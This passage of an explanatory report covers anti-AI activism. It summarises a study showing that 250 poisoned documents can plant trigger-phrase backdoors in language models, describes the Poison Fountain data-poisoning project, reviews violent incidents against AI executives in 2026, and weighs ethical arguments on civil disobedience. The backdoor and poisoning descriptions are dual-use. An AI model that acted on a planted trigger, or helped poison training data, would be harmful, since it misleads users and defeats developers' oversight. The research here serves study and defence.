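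Many website owners block AI crawlers instead. By July 2025 more than one million customers of Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, had done so. Blocking doesn't work against disguised crawlers, but it doesn't harm anyone else.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that poisoning a language model may take far less material than experts had thought. The study was by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison because they train on more text. The researchers tested whether the percentage matters.

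"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025) tested a backdoor meant to make a model produce gibberish when the user's text contained a particular trigger phrase, and behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked in models of every size with 250, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

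The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a given computing budget. The 13-billion-parameter model therefore trained on about 260 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of them.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
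|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, about one training token in 620,000 was poisoned. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the data, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and again when they trained a finished model, Llama 3.1, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the Llama experiment, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. However, they put that backdoor in the kind of much smaller dataset that companies use to teach a finished model how to behave. Companies prepare this data themselves or buy it from contractors, so someone who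 only publishes web pages can't easily poison it.

The study is easy to misread as proof that 250 bad web pages could ruin a chatbot. It leaves several large gaps between the experiment and a frontier model:

- **Size.** By a common rule of thumb, training the largest model took about 2 × 10^22 computing operations, roughly one-thousandth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. The pattern may continue in larger models, but the study did not test them.
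- **Filtering.** The researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. An outsider would have to get them past a company's crawlers and filters first.
- **Later training.** Companies train a model further before they release it. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive this, and additional training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching one.
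- **More harmful behaviour.** Producing gibberish is a simple thing to learn. A backdoor that made an AI agent carry out a harmful plan might need many more examples.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and say they did not demonstrate an attack that works from start to finish. They published partly because they thought defenders would benefit more than attackers. An attacker has to choose the poisoned material first, and a company can then inspect both its data and the finished model.

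A backdoor is also of limited use to activists who want to make a model worse in general, because the model still works normally for everyone who doesn't type the trigger phrase. To degrade a model generally, the poison has to compete with all the correct material on the same subject. A trigger phrase hardly occurs in clean text, so nothing contradicts it, which may be why a fixed number of documents was enough. The Nightshade experiments are probably a better guide to a project like Poison Fountain, because the poison in them had to outweigh clean pictures of the same thing. In those experiments, the amount of poison needed grew with the amount of clean data.

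### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain offers website owners a constantly changing supply of faulty text and code to pass on to AI crawlers. The news site Futurism reported in January 2026 that Poison Fountain had launched the previous week, though Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025.

Poison Fountain's statement of purpose begins by agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. In response, the organisers write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed member told The Register, a technology news site, that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons". Stop AI's members also see machine intelligence as a threat to humanity, but they act openly.

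That argument also counts against Poison Fountain. Poisoned data can affect only future training, not models people have already downloaded, and a company can fall back on data it collected earlier. The method also fits the motive badly. People who fear AI because nobody can reliably control it have little reason to want models that make more unpredictable mistakes, unless those mistakes slow development a great deal.

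The claim that the organisers work for major US AI companies rests on The Register's one anonymous source. CLODO made a similar claim about its members, which nobody confirmed. The Reddit activity that Zhang and colleagues found looks more like a very small project than a movement. The developer wrote more than half of the posts in Poison Fountain's own forum and announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. Most other participants promoted, discussed or questioned the service.

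Interest was limited elsewhere too. Among 931,640 posts in 25 Reddit forums about AI, the researchers found 3,312 that discussed an action or tool against AI. Of these, 465 mentioned Nightshade and 64 mentioned Poison Fountain. Within a given forum, people who posted about such tools were less likely than other members to post abuse, so the typical participant does not seem to be among the angriest.

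There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has changed a frontier model's behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues found 14 of its documents in the January to June 2026 archives of Common Crawl, which developers use as a source of training data. They also checked a sample of 322 documents from the service by hand and found errors in only 68%. If the archived documents are typical, four or five of them contain no errors.

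The number that AI companies hold could be much higher, because they run their own crawlers and do not publish what they collect. Filters may miss some of this material, since the public ones the researchers tested judge a document mainly by its form and do not check whether it is true. But companies have other ways to correct a model's coding habits, such as running the programs it writes and rewarding it for those that work. An effect large enough to slow a company down would also be hard to hide from its customers, and nobody has reported one so far.

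### The effect on other users

Glaze affects people who try to imitate a particular artist, whereas Nightshade would affect everyone who uses the poisoned model, including people who have never copied anyone's work. A wrong picture usually does little harm, but faulty code and false facts can do more. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* warned in August 2026 of "collateral damage", because hospitals, banks and government agencies also use AI models. The experiment with medical misinformation suggests the concern is reasonable, though no one has shown that Poison Fountain has caused such harm.

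The harm would also tend to fall on people who are not building frontier AI. If a company notices that a model writes bad code, it can fix the problem before release, at some expense. If the errors are subtle enough to pass its tests, the company may lose nothing for months while its customers rely on the faulty code. The largest companies can also afford better filters and licensed data. University researchers and small developers who train on public datasets cannot avoid poisoned data as easily.

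Some people defend data poisoning as an ethical form of civil disobedience, according to *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*. The description fits Nightshade better than Poison Fountain. Nightshade's makers gave their names, explained their method and warned the companies, and an artist who uses it alters only their own pictures. Poison Fountain's organisers announced their aim but stayed anonymous. Whether or not this breaks any computer-misuse law, a programmer who copied one of its errors from a chatbot would probably never learn where it came from, and would have nobody to hold responsible.

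## Attacks on people and threats against staff, spring 2026

Poison Fountain's organisers want to damage AI systems, but two attackers targeted people in April 2026. One attacked the home of a city councilman in Indianapolis, and the other attacked Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The attacks were four days apart and injured no one. Police have not identified the Indianapolis attacker, and the defendant in the San Francisco case has pleaded not guilty.

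### The attack of 10 April

Most of what the public knows about the San Francisco attack comes from a federal criminal complaint, which the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, summarised in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*. Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, allegedly travelled to San Francisco from his home near Houston to kill Altman. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April he allegedly threw a firebomb, which landed on a metal gate at Altman's home and started a small fire. Less than an hour later he was at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). There he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and told security guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him with incendiary devices and fuel. The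 complaint does not name Altman or OpenAI, but both confirmed they were the targets, as Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*.

Police also found him carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning". Prosecutors say that Moreno-Gama wrote it, and that it called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors and listed names and supposed addresses. He allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. He also emailed a version to representatives of his former college in Texas that day. The document ended with a letter telling Altman what to do "if by some miracle you live". This wording is relevant to the murder charges because it suggests that the writer expected the attack to be fatal.

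Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. (Federal law treats a firebomb as a firearm.) California's case is more serious. Its eight charges include two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, alleges that Moreno-Gama tried to kill a security guard at the house as well as Altman. She said the state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life.

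Neither federal charge requires proof of a political motive. In the announcement, US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Some news reports quoted him but omitted this condition.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. He has also pleaded not guilty to the federal charges, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters in April that the case was "a property crime at best" because nobody was hurt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Judge Kenneth Wine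 called Moreno-Gama a danger to the public and kept him in jail.

The absence of injuries helps the defence less than Ward suggested. Attempted murder requires an intent to kill and a direct step towards doing it, and the step still counts if it fails completely. The defence can fairly point out that the fire got no further than the gate, but the document, if Moreno-Gama wrote it, is strong evidence of what he wanted to happen.

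His state of mind may matter more. By July Ward was saying that the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. California allows some defendants with a mental illness to enter "diversion", in which a court suspends the case while they are treated and can dismiss the charges if the treatment succeeds. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that his lawyers were seeking diversion. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard on 8 July that he had a qualifying diagnosis, but Ward said afterwards that the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial. Exame's report of 24 October mentions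 his pleas but no verdict.

### His ties to organised groups

PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier. He posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI acknowledged that one was "ambiguous". Stop AI gave a similar account of his short time on its own forum. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate about AI. Discord banned Moreno-Gama three days after the attack.

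Both protest groups had reason to play down the connection, but their accounts are fairly credible because investigators can get the messages from Discord and check them. Anyone could join these forums, so his posts show that he was interested in the groups' arguments, but they don't show that anyone in the groups encouraged or directed him.

Police considered whether he had help. On 8 April a young woman phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout on his behalf, according to records that the *San Francisco Chronicle* obtained and Maxwell summarised. He spent that night in Redding, about 200 miles to the north, and the authorities have not explained why. Two days after the attack a housekeeper found a gun in a hotel room registered to him. The gun may matter at trial, but the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. In October, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026)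 examined the attack for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. McCabe found no organisation behind the attack, according to Exame.

### Other incidents and the evidence of motive

Journalists and researchers often list the attack on Altman's home with several other incidents from the same spring. The evidence that opposition to AI motivated the incidents varies widely.

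| Incident | Target | Evidence of motive | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April, Indianapolis | City councilman's home | Note against data centres | Strong, though the attacker is unknown |
| 10 April, San Francisco | Altman and OpenAI | Document and alleged statements to guards | Strong, though untested at trial |
| 12 April, San Francisco | Unclear; gunfire near Altman's home | Place and timing only | Very weak |
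| 15 April, Anthropic's lobby | An Anthropic executive | A man's claim that someone would kill the executive | Weak |
| April, online | Children of Anthropic employees | Complaint about an alleged theft | Weak |
| June, White House | A martial arts event | One grievance among several | Weak |

The first attack was in Indianapolis. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city council member, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a zoning change for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Gibson supported the project, but many residents opposed it because of its water and energy use and pollution. Police concluded that the attacker had chosen the house deliberately, and the FBI joined the investigation. Nobody had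 been arrested by late October, according to Exame.

The note makes the immediate motive fairly clear, unless someone left it to mislead the police. It does not show what the attacker thought about AI, so the shooting is weak evidence about the movement against frontier AI in particular.

Gunfire occurred near Altman's home on 12 April, two days after the earlier attack. The location does not establish a motive, though the timing suggested a copycat. McCabe did not include the incident among the attacks he counted.

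*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the incidents at Anthropic based on police and other records. On 15 April a man entered the company's lobby by following closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a guard an envelope with a top executive's name on it, said the executive was "going to be killed", and said he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. He may have been making a threat, but taken literally his words were a warning about someone else, and he could also have been confused or unwell.

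The other case is plainly a threat, if the allegation is true. A man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted that he would mutilate employees' children as "punishment" for something he believed the company had stolen. That sounds more like a personal grudge than a campaign to stop AI. Ellis and colleagues also reported that San Francisco police had responded to several other threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The motive matters a great deal to anyone using these cases to measure how violent the opposition to AI has become, though it makes little difference to how frightening a threat is for employees.

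At least one account of the June plot exaggerates a minor motive. The FBI said it had foiled a plan to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones. The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) lists opposition to AI data centres among the plotters' motives. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, quotes an affidavit that supports a narrower claim. One suspect had recently been in contact with an "ultra-religious and anti-government" group whose concerns included data centres using up local water.

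Two more cases are even less connected to AI laboratories. tportal's *Mislili su da znaju sve opasnosti AI-a*, a Croatian article drawing on *Guardian* reporting, describes the April arrest in Rome of an Italian influencer accused of planning Kaczynski-inspired attacks on technology targets. It also reports that two self-described eco-fascists who attacked a mosque in San Diego in May mentioned AI-generated content in their manifesto. They chose to kill people at a mosque, so AI can hardly have been their main motive.

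### The Zizians

Discussions of violence and AI often mention the "Zizians", a small group that formed around a blogger known as Ziz LaSota. Its members came out of the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, a social circle interested in logical reasoning and marked by a fear that AI could cause human extinction. They combined that fear with militant veganism and came to see the community's leading organisations as corrupt. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others during a protest at a retreat held by one of those organisations, the Center for Applied Rationality.

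Investigators have since linked people associated with the group to four killings. The parents of one associate were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania at the end of 2022. In January 2025 a landlord in Vallejo, California, was stabbed to death. He had been expected to testify against former tenants from the group over an earlier attack on him. Three days later a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont. Prosecutors have brought murder charges over the Vallejo and Vermont deaths.

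None of the four victims worked on AI, and none of the killings would have slowed an AI project. The Zizians are relevant because some of them started from the same concerns as PauseAI and Stop AI. The case suggests that a strong belief in a coming catastrophe does not protect people from becoming violent, particularly when a small group cuts itself off from friends who disagree. But the apparent conflicts were with a landlord, relatives and the police. The attacks of April 2026 killed nobody, so counting the Zizians as anti-AI attackers would raise the death toll from zero to four.

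### Counting the attacks

McCabe counted only attacks that met the CSIS definition of terrorism. According to Exame, that definition covers violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and who want to advance a political aim by intimidating or coercing a wider audience. He found two such attacks, at Gibson's and Altman's homes. Neither killed anyone, and he found no link between the two attackers.

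The total is so low partly because the definition excludes threats, including what happened at Anthropic, and damage to property. McCabe reports separately that vandals in the United States had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's AI licence-plate cameras by early September 2026. A wider definition could therefore produce a count in the hundreds, but almost all of it would be destroyed cameras that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

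McCabe had to do some guesswork about intent even for the two attacks he counted. No court has decided whether Moreno-Gama intended to kill, and nobody knows what the Indianapolis attacker intended. But firing 13 shots into the door of an occupied house at night is dangerous enough that McCabe's reading seems reasonable.

Attackers motivated by other causes have killed far more people. In a 2025 study of left-wing terrorism, CSIS attributed 112 deaths in the United States over roughly the previous decade to right-wing attackers, 82 to jihadists and 13 to left-wing attackers. Deaths are a crude measure of a new threat, because luck had a lot to do with nobody being killed in April. But the threat is still tiny by comparison, and two attacks are too few to establish a trend.

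McCabe found reasons for both concern and restraint in historical cases. In South Africa, members of the African National Congress turned to sabotage in 1961, after police shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation. They had concluded that peaceful politics could no longer work. The movement against nuclear power stayed mostly peaceful through the Cold War, despite some damage to property. Opponents of AI in the United States are much closer to the position of the anti-nuclear movement, since they can vote, sue and demonstrate, and political parties have begun to take up their concerns about jobs, privacy and corporate power.

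McCabe thinks opposition to AI could become a new motive for terrorism, but that the cases so far do not amount to a wave. He would take the threat more seriously if attackers began to coordinate or copy one another's methods, if extremist communities openly endorsed violence against the industry, or if more people came to believe that protests and elections could not stop AI. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas have already put up banners and stickers that combine opposition to data centres with hatred of Jews. They appear to be using a popular local cause to recruit, and McCabe found no sign that they were organising attacks on the industry.

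Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, had been less cautious in June, writing that the trend towards anti-technology violence "is accelerating". Her category was broader than McCabe's and included sabotage by German leftists and the San Diego mosque attack. When McCabe published his study in October, he had counted no new cases since April.

### What people read online

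*Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (Abrams, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of violent opposition to technology. It was published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), which researches how extremists use the internet. Some extremists have a purely technological goal, such as destroying AI or the whole industrial system. Others belong to an existing movement with different aims, such as eco-fascism, and add hostility to technology to its ideology. Under this distinction, Moreno-Gama belongs to the first kind, on the prosecutors' account, and the San Diego attackers belong to the second.

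Many older anti-technology extremists, including Kaczynski's followers, regard technology as a single "mega-machine" whose parts all depend on one another, so that only its complete destruction would free people. Someone can fear extinction from superintelligence without believing any of this. The published parts of "Your Last Warning" are about AI and the people who build and fund it, and contain no objection to electricity or factories. In her June article, Abrams argued that AI is now producing its own worldview, which can lead to violence without an older ideology. The document is consistent with her argument, but a single defendant's writing is limited evidence for it.

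She mainly argues in the GNET study that anti-technology posts on social media may lead to violence, or let other extremist groups exploit people's grievances. Her selected examples can show that such posts exist and what they contain, but not how many viewers became violent or whether those who did would have done so anyway. She also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. That is better evidence, but people who distrust institutions may be more likely both to fear technology and to approve of violence, and very few people who approve of violence in a survey ever commit any.

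### Why a few people turn to violence

Critics of groups like Stop AI blame warnings of extinction for such attacks. The San Francisco case partly supports this. According to the complaint, Moreno-Gama wrote about "our impending extinction", and he had spent time on the forums of two groups that warn of it. These beliefs probably explain why he allegedly chose Altman, but not why he allegedly chose to kill, since a great many people have heard the same warnings and McCabe's count includes only one attack by someone who cited them. The beliefs have no known connection to the shooting in Indianapolis.

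Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, puts more of the blame on what he calls "AI evangelism". The National reported that at an event in Washington in July, he argued that executives who describe AI as inevitable and certain to change everything can make vulnerable people desperate. If nobody can stop the technology by ordinary means, violence may seem the only option left. The unnamed member of Poison Fountain gave almost the same reasoning for the project's turn to data poisoning. The argument fits Moreno-Gama less well, because he sent a last warning and urged a chief executive to redeem himself, which suggests he thought the outcome could still change.

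There is even less evidence of economic grievance as a motive in these cases. Veilleux-Lepage includes the prospect of mass unemployment among the pressures that could lead to violence, and polls show that the fear is common. But there is no public evidence that Moreno-Gama acted because of lost work, and the Indianapolis residents' known complaints were about water, energy and pollution. If AI causes enough job losses, they may motivate attacks later.

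A personal crisis could explain why one person acted when thousands with the same fears did not. Ward's claim that Moreno-Gama was psychotic is so far only the defence's account, although the court heard that he had a qualifying diagnosis. 1News' *Suspect of OpenAI CEO's home attack was in 'mental health crisis'* (2026) reports that she has also said he is autistic, but autism is lifelong and does not explain a sudden attack. The FBI's Matt Cobo called the attack planned and targeted, but that may not count against a crisis, because people with delusions can make elaborate plans. Psychosis also tends to take its content from the world around the patient, so an illness and a set of ideas about AI could both have been necessary for the attack to happen.

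There is some evidence that Moreno-Gama was imitating Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. The article by Ellis and colleagues links to an earlier *Wall Street Journal* report that Moreno-Gama had called online for "Luigi-ing" tech chief executives. There is no evidence that he was imitating the shooting in Indianapolis, which is unlikely to have prompted his journey because it happened on 6 April, the day he checked into his San Francisco hotel. He also allegedly wrote that he had to "lead by example", which suggests that he hoped others would imitate him. Hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and child in the hope that it would dissuade the next attacker.

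The Indianapolis shooting fits best with McCabe's concern about people who give up on peaceful politics. Opponents of the data centre had lost an official decision only five days earlier. But many people lost that decision and only one is known to have responded with a gun, so defeat alone cannot explain the shooting either. At the same July event, Mauro Lubrano, the Bath researcher, repeated his warning against confusing peaceful opponents with extremists, and Veilleux-Lepage agreed. Lubrano added that listening to people harmed by technology could reduce the violence. If he is right, officials who treat every objector as a potential attacker would make the problem worse by confirming the belief that ordinary objections get nowhere.

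## Whether the danger of AI could justify lawbreaking or force

After the April attack on Sam Altman's home, people who do not fear AI again put a challenge to those who do: if AI may kill everyone, why not use violence to stop it? The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, collected examples. One man wrote that if Altman and other leading researchers were likely to cause human extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified". Another told worried people to have the courage of their convictions or shut up. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

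1. Superintelligence would probably kill everyone.
2. A small number of known people are building it and will not stop voluntarily.
3. People may use force, even deadly force, to stop someone from killing the innocent.
4. Anyone who believes all this should approve of violence against those who are building it.
5. The people who warn about extinction condemn such violence.
6. They must therefore be insincere about either the danger or the violence.

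Some who use this argument conclude that the warnings are insincere and can be ignored, while others conclude that the warnings are too dangerous to express. Neither conclusion bears on whether superintelligence would be safe, because a true belief can also inspire violence.

The danger of AI alone would not justify force. People may use force to defend others only if it would help and nothing milder would do. For example, someone may shoot a gunman to protect a crowd, but not if the shot would leave the crowd in just as much danger.

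### Why people who fear extinction reject private violence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), his reply to the April attack, he argues mainly that violence would not work. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut down its research, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its computer chips. Preventing one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler, but in his view stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5% of humanity.

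Yudkowsky concludes that only a worldwide ban could help. He wants governments to gather the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He says openly that such a treaty would rest on force, but he distinguishes this from a private attack. Under a working legal system, people can learn the rules, obey them and expect the state to leave them alone, which is impossible with an unknown number of private attackers who each have their own rules.

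Yudkowsky made his best-known case for state force in the *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Critics often describe this as a call to bomb data centres. Yudkowsky replies that he meant states enforcing a treaty with conventional weapons after diplomacy had failed, never bombings by individuals. He has been less careful elsewhere. A commenter on his 2026 essay recalled an interview in which he imagined a treaty that provided for using nuclear weapons, and another quoted his later apology for that remark.

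The *Time* article is about governments, so it is not evidence that Yudkowsky favours private attacks. Its proposal is still extreme, since a war with a nuclear state could kill millions. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* saw it as a reason to reject "naive utilitarianism", the habit of accepting shocking acts whenever their benefits seem to outweigh their harms. A commenter on another copy of the article thought the answer depended on the probability of catastrophe. This commenter considered Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk was 1%, but wrote that at 50% or more "we all become Butlerian Jihadists", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

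Yudkowsky denies that greater certainty about the danger of AI would make violence reasonable. He writes that killing puppies doesn't cure a child's cancer, however sure the parents are of the diagnosis. A commenter objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on AI, and an attacker may think that removing him would gain time. Another pointed out that violence could help a little and still be worse than the alternatives. These criticisms are fair, since losing its chief executive might delay a company by weeks or months. But Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that the harm an attack would do to the campaign for a treaty would outweigh the good of any such delay.

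A third commenter questioned the distinction between force used by states and force used by anyone else, arguing that states sometimes use force capriciously and that Parliament, in the English Civil War, drew its legitimacy from norms the king was violating. This is a reasonable objection to treating all state force as lawful, but it does little to justify violence by a lone attacker, who represents nobody and follows no rules that others could learn.

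Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky spent so long on whether violence works. If ineffectiveness were the only objection to violence, people might drop that objection as soon as they thought of a more promising attack. Mowshowitz says that violence would be immoral even if it were effective, and that people concentrate on its ineffectiveness because almost everyone already agrees that it is wrong.

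He also points out that some supporters of faster AI development have called for violence against its critics, arguing that AI will cure diseases and that anyone who delays it is therefore a murderer. If a sincere belief in enormous stakes were enough to justify force, both sides would be equally justified in attacking each other. People who disagree this deeply about the facts have a strong reason to leave force to shared institutions.

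### Whether the warnings invite violence

Critics reply that condemning violence is not enough. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) suggests that the apocalyptic framing of AI risk may have become "dangerous in itself". Even if a speaker rejects violence in every speech, a desperate listener may still conclude that it is justified. Altman made a milder appeal after the attack. He wrote that fear about AI "is justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", Lozano and Oyekanmi reported.

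Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* argues that AI executives spread the fear themselves. They told the public and Congress that their technology could destroy the world, which Gizmodo considers partly a sales tactic, and now they tell everyone to calm down. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* calls the violence morally wrong but also asks who first inflamed the debate. The executives' own warnings make it hard to blame protest groups alone, but don't excuse anyone else's rhetoric.

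Mowshowitz suggests that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, but should not call its developers "murderers" or "evil", or say that the companies brought an attack on themselves. The Stop AI protester who called Neil Buddy Shah a murderer in 2025 broke this rule. The rule is sensible because calling someone a murderer, unlike making a prediction that people can debate, singles out a person for an angry listener to punish.

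The rule would not remove all of the risk. The document that police found on Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly contained such a prediction. But a ban on such predictions would also silence scientists and executives who sincerely believe them. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders must ask their followers to behave, and argues that society can't let one disturbed person's possible reaction decide which dangers everyone else may discuss.

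### Rawls on civil disobedience

Between a lawful warning and a firebomb there are many acts that break the law without hurting anyone. The best-known account of when such acts are justified comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, sets three conditions for a democracy that is already "nearly just":

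- The protesters oppose a substantial and clear injustice, preferably a denial of basic liberties or equal opportunity.
- They have appealed to the majority in good faith by normal political means, and failed.
- Other groups with equally good claims could do the same without causing serious disorder.

A door blockade like Stop AI's comes close to fitting Rawls's account of civil disobedience. The protesters acted openly, hurt nobody and waited for the police. They were not protesting against trespass law, but Rawls allows people to break one law to protest about something else.

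The harder condition is that the injustice must be clear. Everyone can see when a minority is unable to vote. Rawls contrasts this with economic policy, where judgments depend on speculative theories and extensive statistics, and he would normally leave such disputes to the political process. The danger of superintelligence is more speculative still. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised anti-nuclear protests on similar grounds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. The philosopher Robert Goodin replied that the line between injustice and bad policy is arbitrary.

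Stop AI could argue that it is protesting an injustice, because AI companies expose people to a risk of death without their consent. This is a serious argument, and Guido Reichstadter put a version of it to Anthropic during his hunger strike. But drivers and power companies also impose small risks on strangers without asking them. Whether AI companies are doing something much worse depends on how large the risk is, which the two sides dispute.

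Rawls's condition about other groups is easier to meet, because the blockades so far have been too few to threaten public order. But if Stop AI is entitled to block a door, so are artists, opponents of data centres and patients who want faster medical AI. Rawls warned that injured minorities are tempted to think their own claim is as strong as anyone's.

The purpose of a blockade matters too. Rawls treats civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice and distinguishes it from militant obstruction. A sit-in meant to alert the public can meet this standard, but a plan to barricade OpenAI until it can no longer operate does not. Many later writers find the distinction too strict. Martin Luther King thought that appeals to conscience also needed "constructive coercive power".

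Rawls's definition of civil disobedience excludes anonymous data poisoning, because it is secret. Smashing a door hardly fits either, though some scholars would accept minor damage that clearly expresses the protesters' message, such as hammering on the nose cone of a warhead. His definition also excludes attacks on people. Rawls accepts that militant resistance may be right in a deeply unjust state. An activist could claim that the United States is one, but would have to show it from how the country treats its citizens, since the danger of AI would not be enough.

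### Delmas on uncivil disobedience

In *A Duty to Resist*, the philosopher Candice Delmas defends some acts that Rawls's account leaves out. She argues that covert, evasive, offensive or violent lawbreaking can be justified, and is sometimes required, even in a legitimate state. Her examples include leaks of classified information, sabotage, armed self-defence and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic. She bases the duty to resist on justice, fairness, membership of a political community, and the "Samaritan duty" to help people in danger. She does not think that acting on principle is enough to justify breaking the law.

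The Samaritan duty fits the fear of extinction best, since everyone would be in danger. But a rescuer needs good evidence that the danger is real, and Delmas mostly has in mind injustices that people are already suffering. According to a review of *A Duty to Resist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks uncivil methods are needed against the more severe and intractable kinds of oppression.

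Delmas's introduction describes the Freedom Riders, who defied segregation on buses in the American South in 1961. By the end of that summer, more than 300 activists were in Mississippi's state penitentiary. Delmas explains that the federal government then enforced an existing Supreme Court ruling in their favor. Opponents of frontier AI have no such ruling for a government to enforce.

Leaks are perhaps the easiest of the acts open to AI's opponents to justify on her account, because an employee who reveals a hidden danger gives other people evidence and lets them decide what to do. Data poisoning is harder to defend, because a poisoned model may keep giving wrong answers to people who have nothing to do with the dispute. A denial-of-service attack is also covert and digital, but the website recovers when the traffic stops. Armed self-defence would not justify the April attack either, since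 it means resisting an attacker, and an executive asleep at home is not attacking anyone in the ordinary sense.

### Malm's case for sabotage

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, made a widely read case for sabotage by climate activists in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argues that the climate movement is too attached to nonviolence, and that militant wings helped earlier causes such as votes for women. He wants activists to damage machines that burn fossil fuels, so that investing in them becomes risky and governments feel pressure to ban them. He accepts that destroying property is a form of violence but considers it far less serious than hurting people, which he rules out.

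Critics doubt both Malm's history and his strategy. Militants and peaceful mass movements often worked at the same time, so it is hard to know which of them won. Fire and explosives can also accidentally kill workers. The Canadian writer James Wilt objected that Malm largely ignored what the police and courts would do to people who followed his advice.

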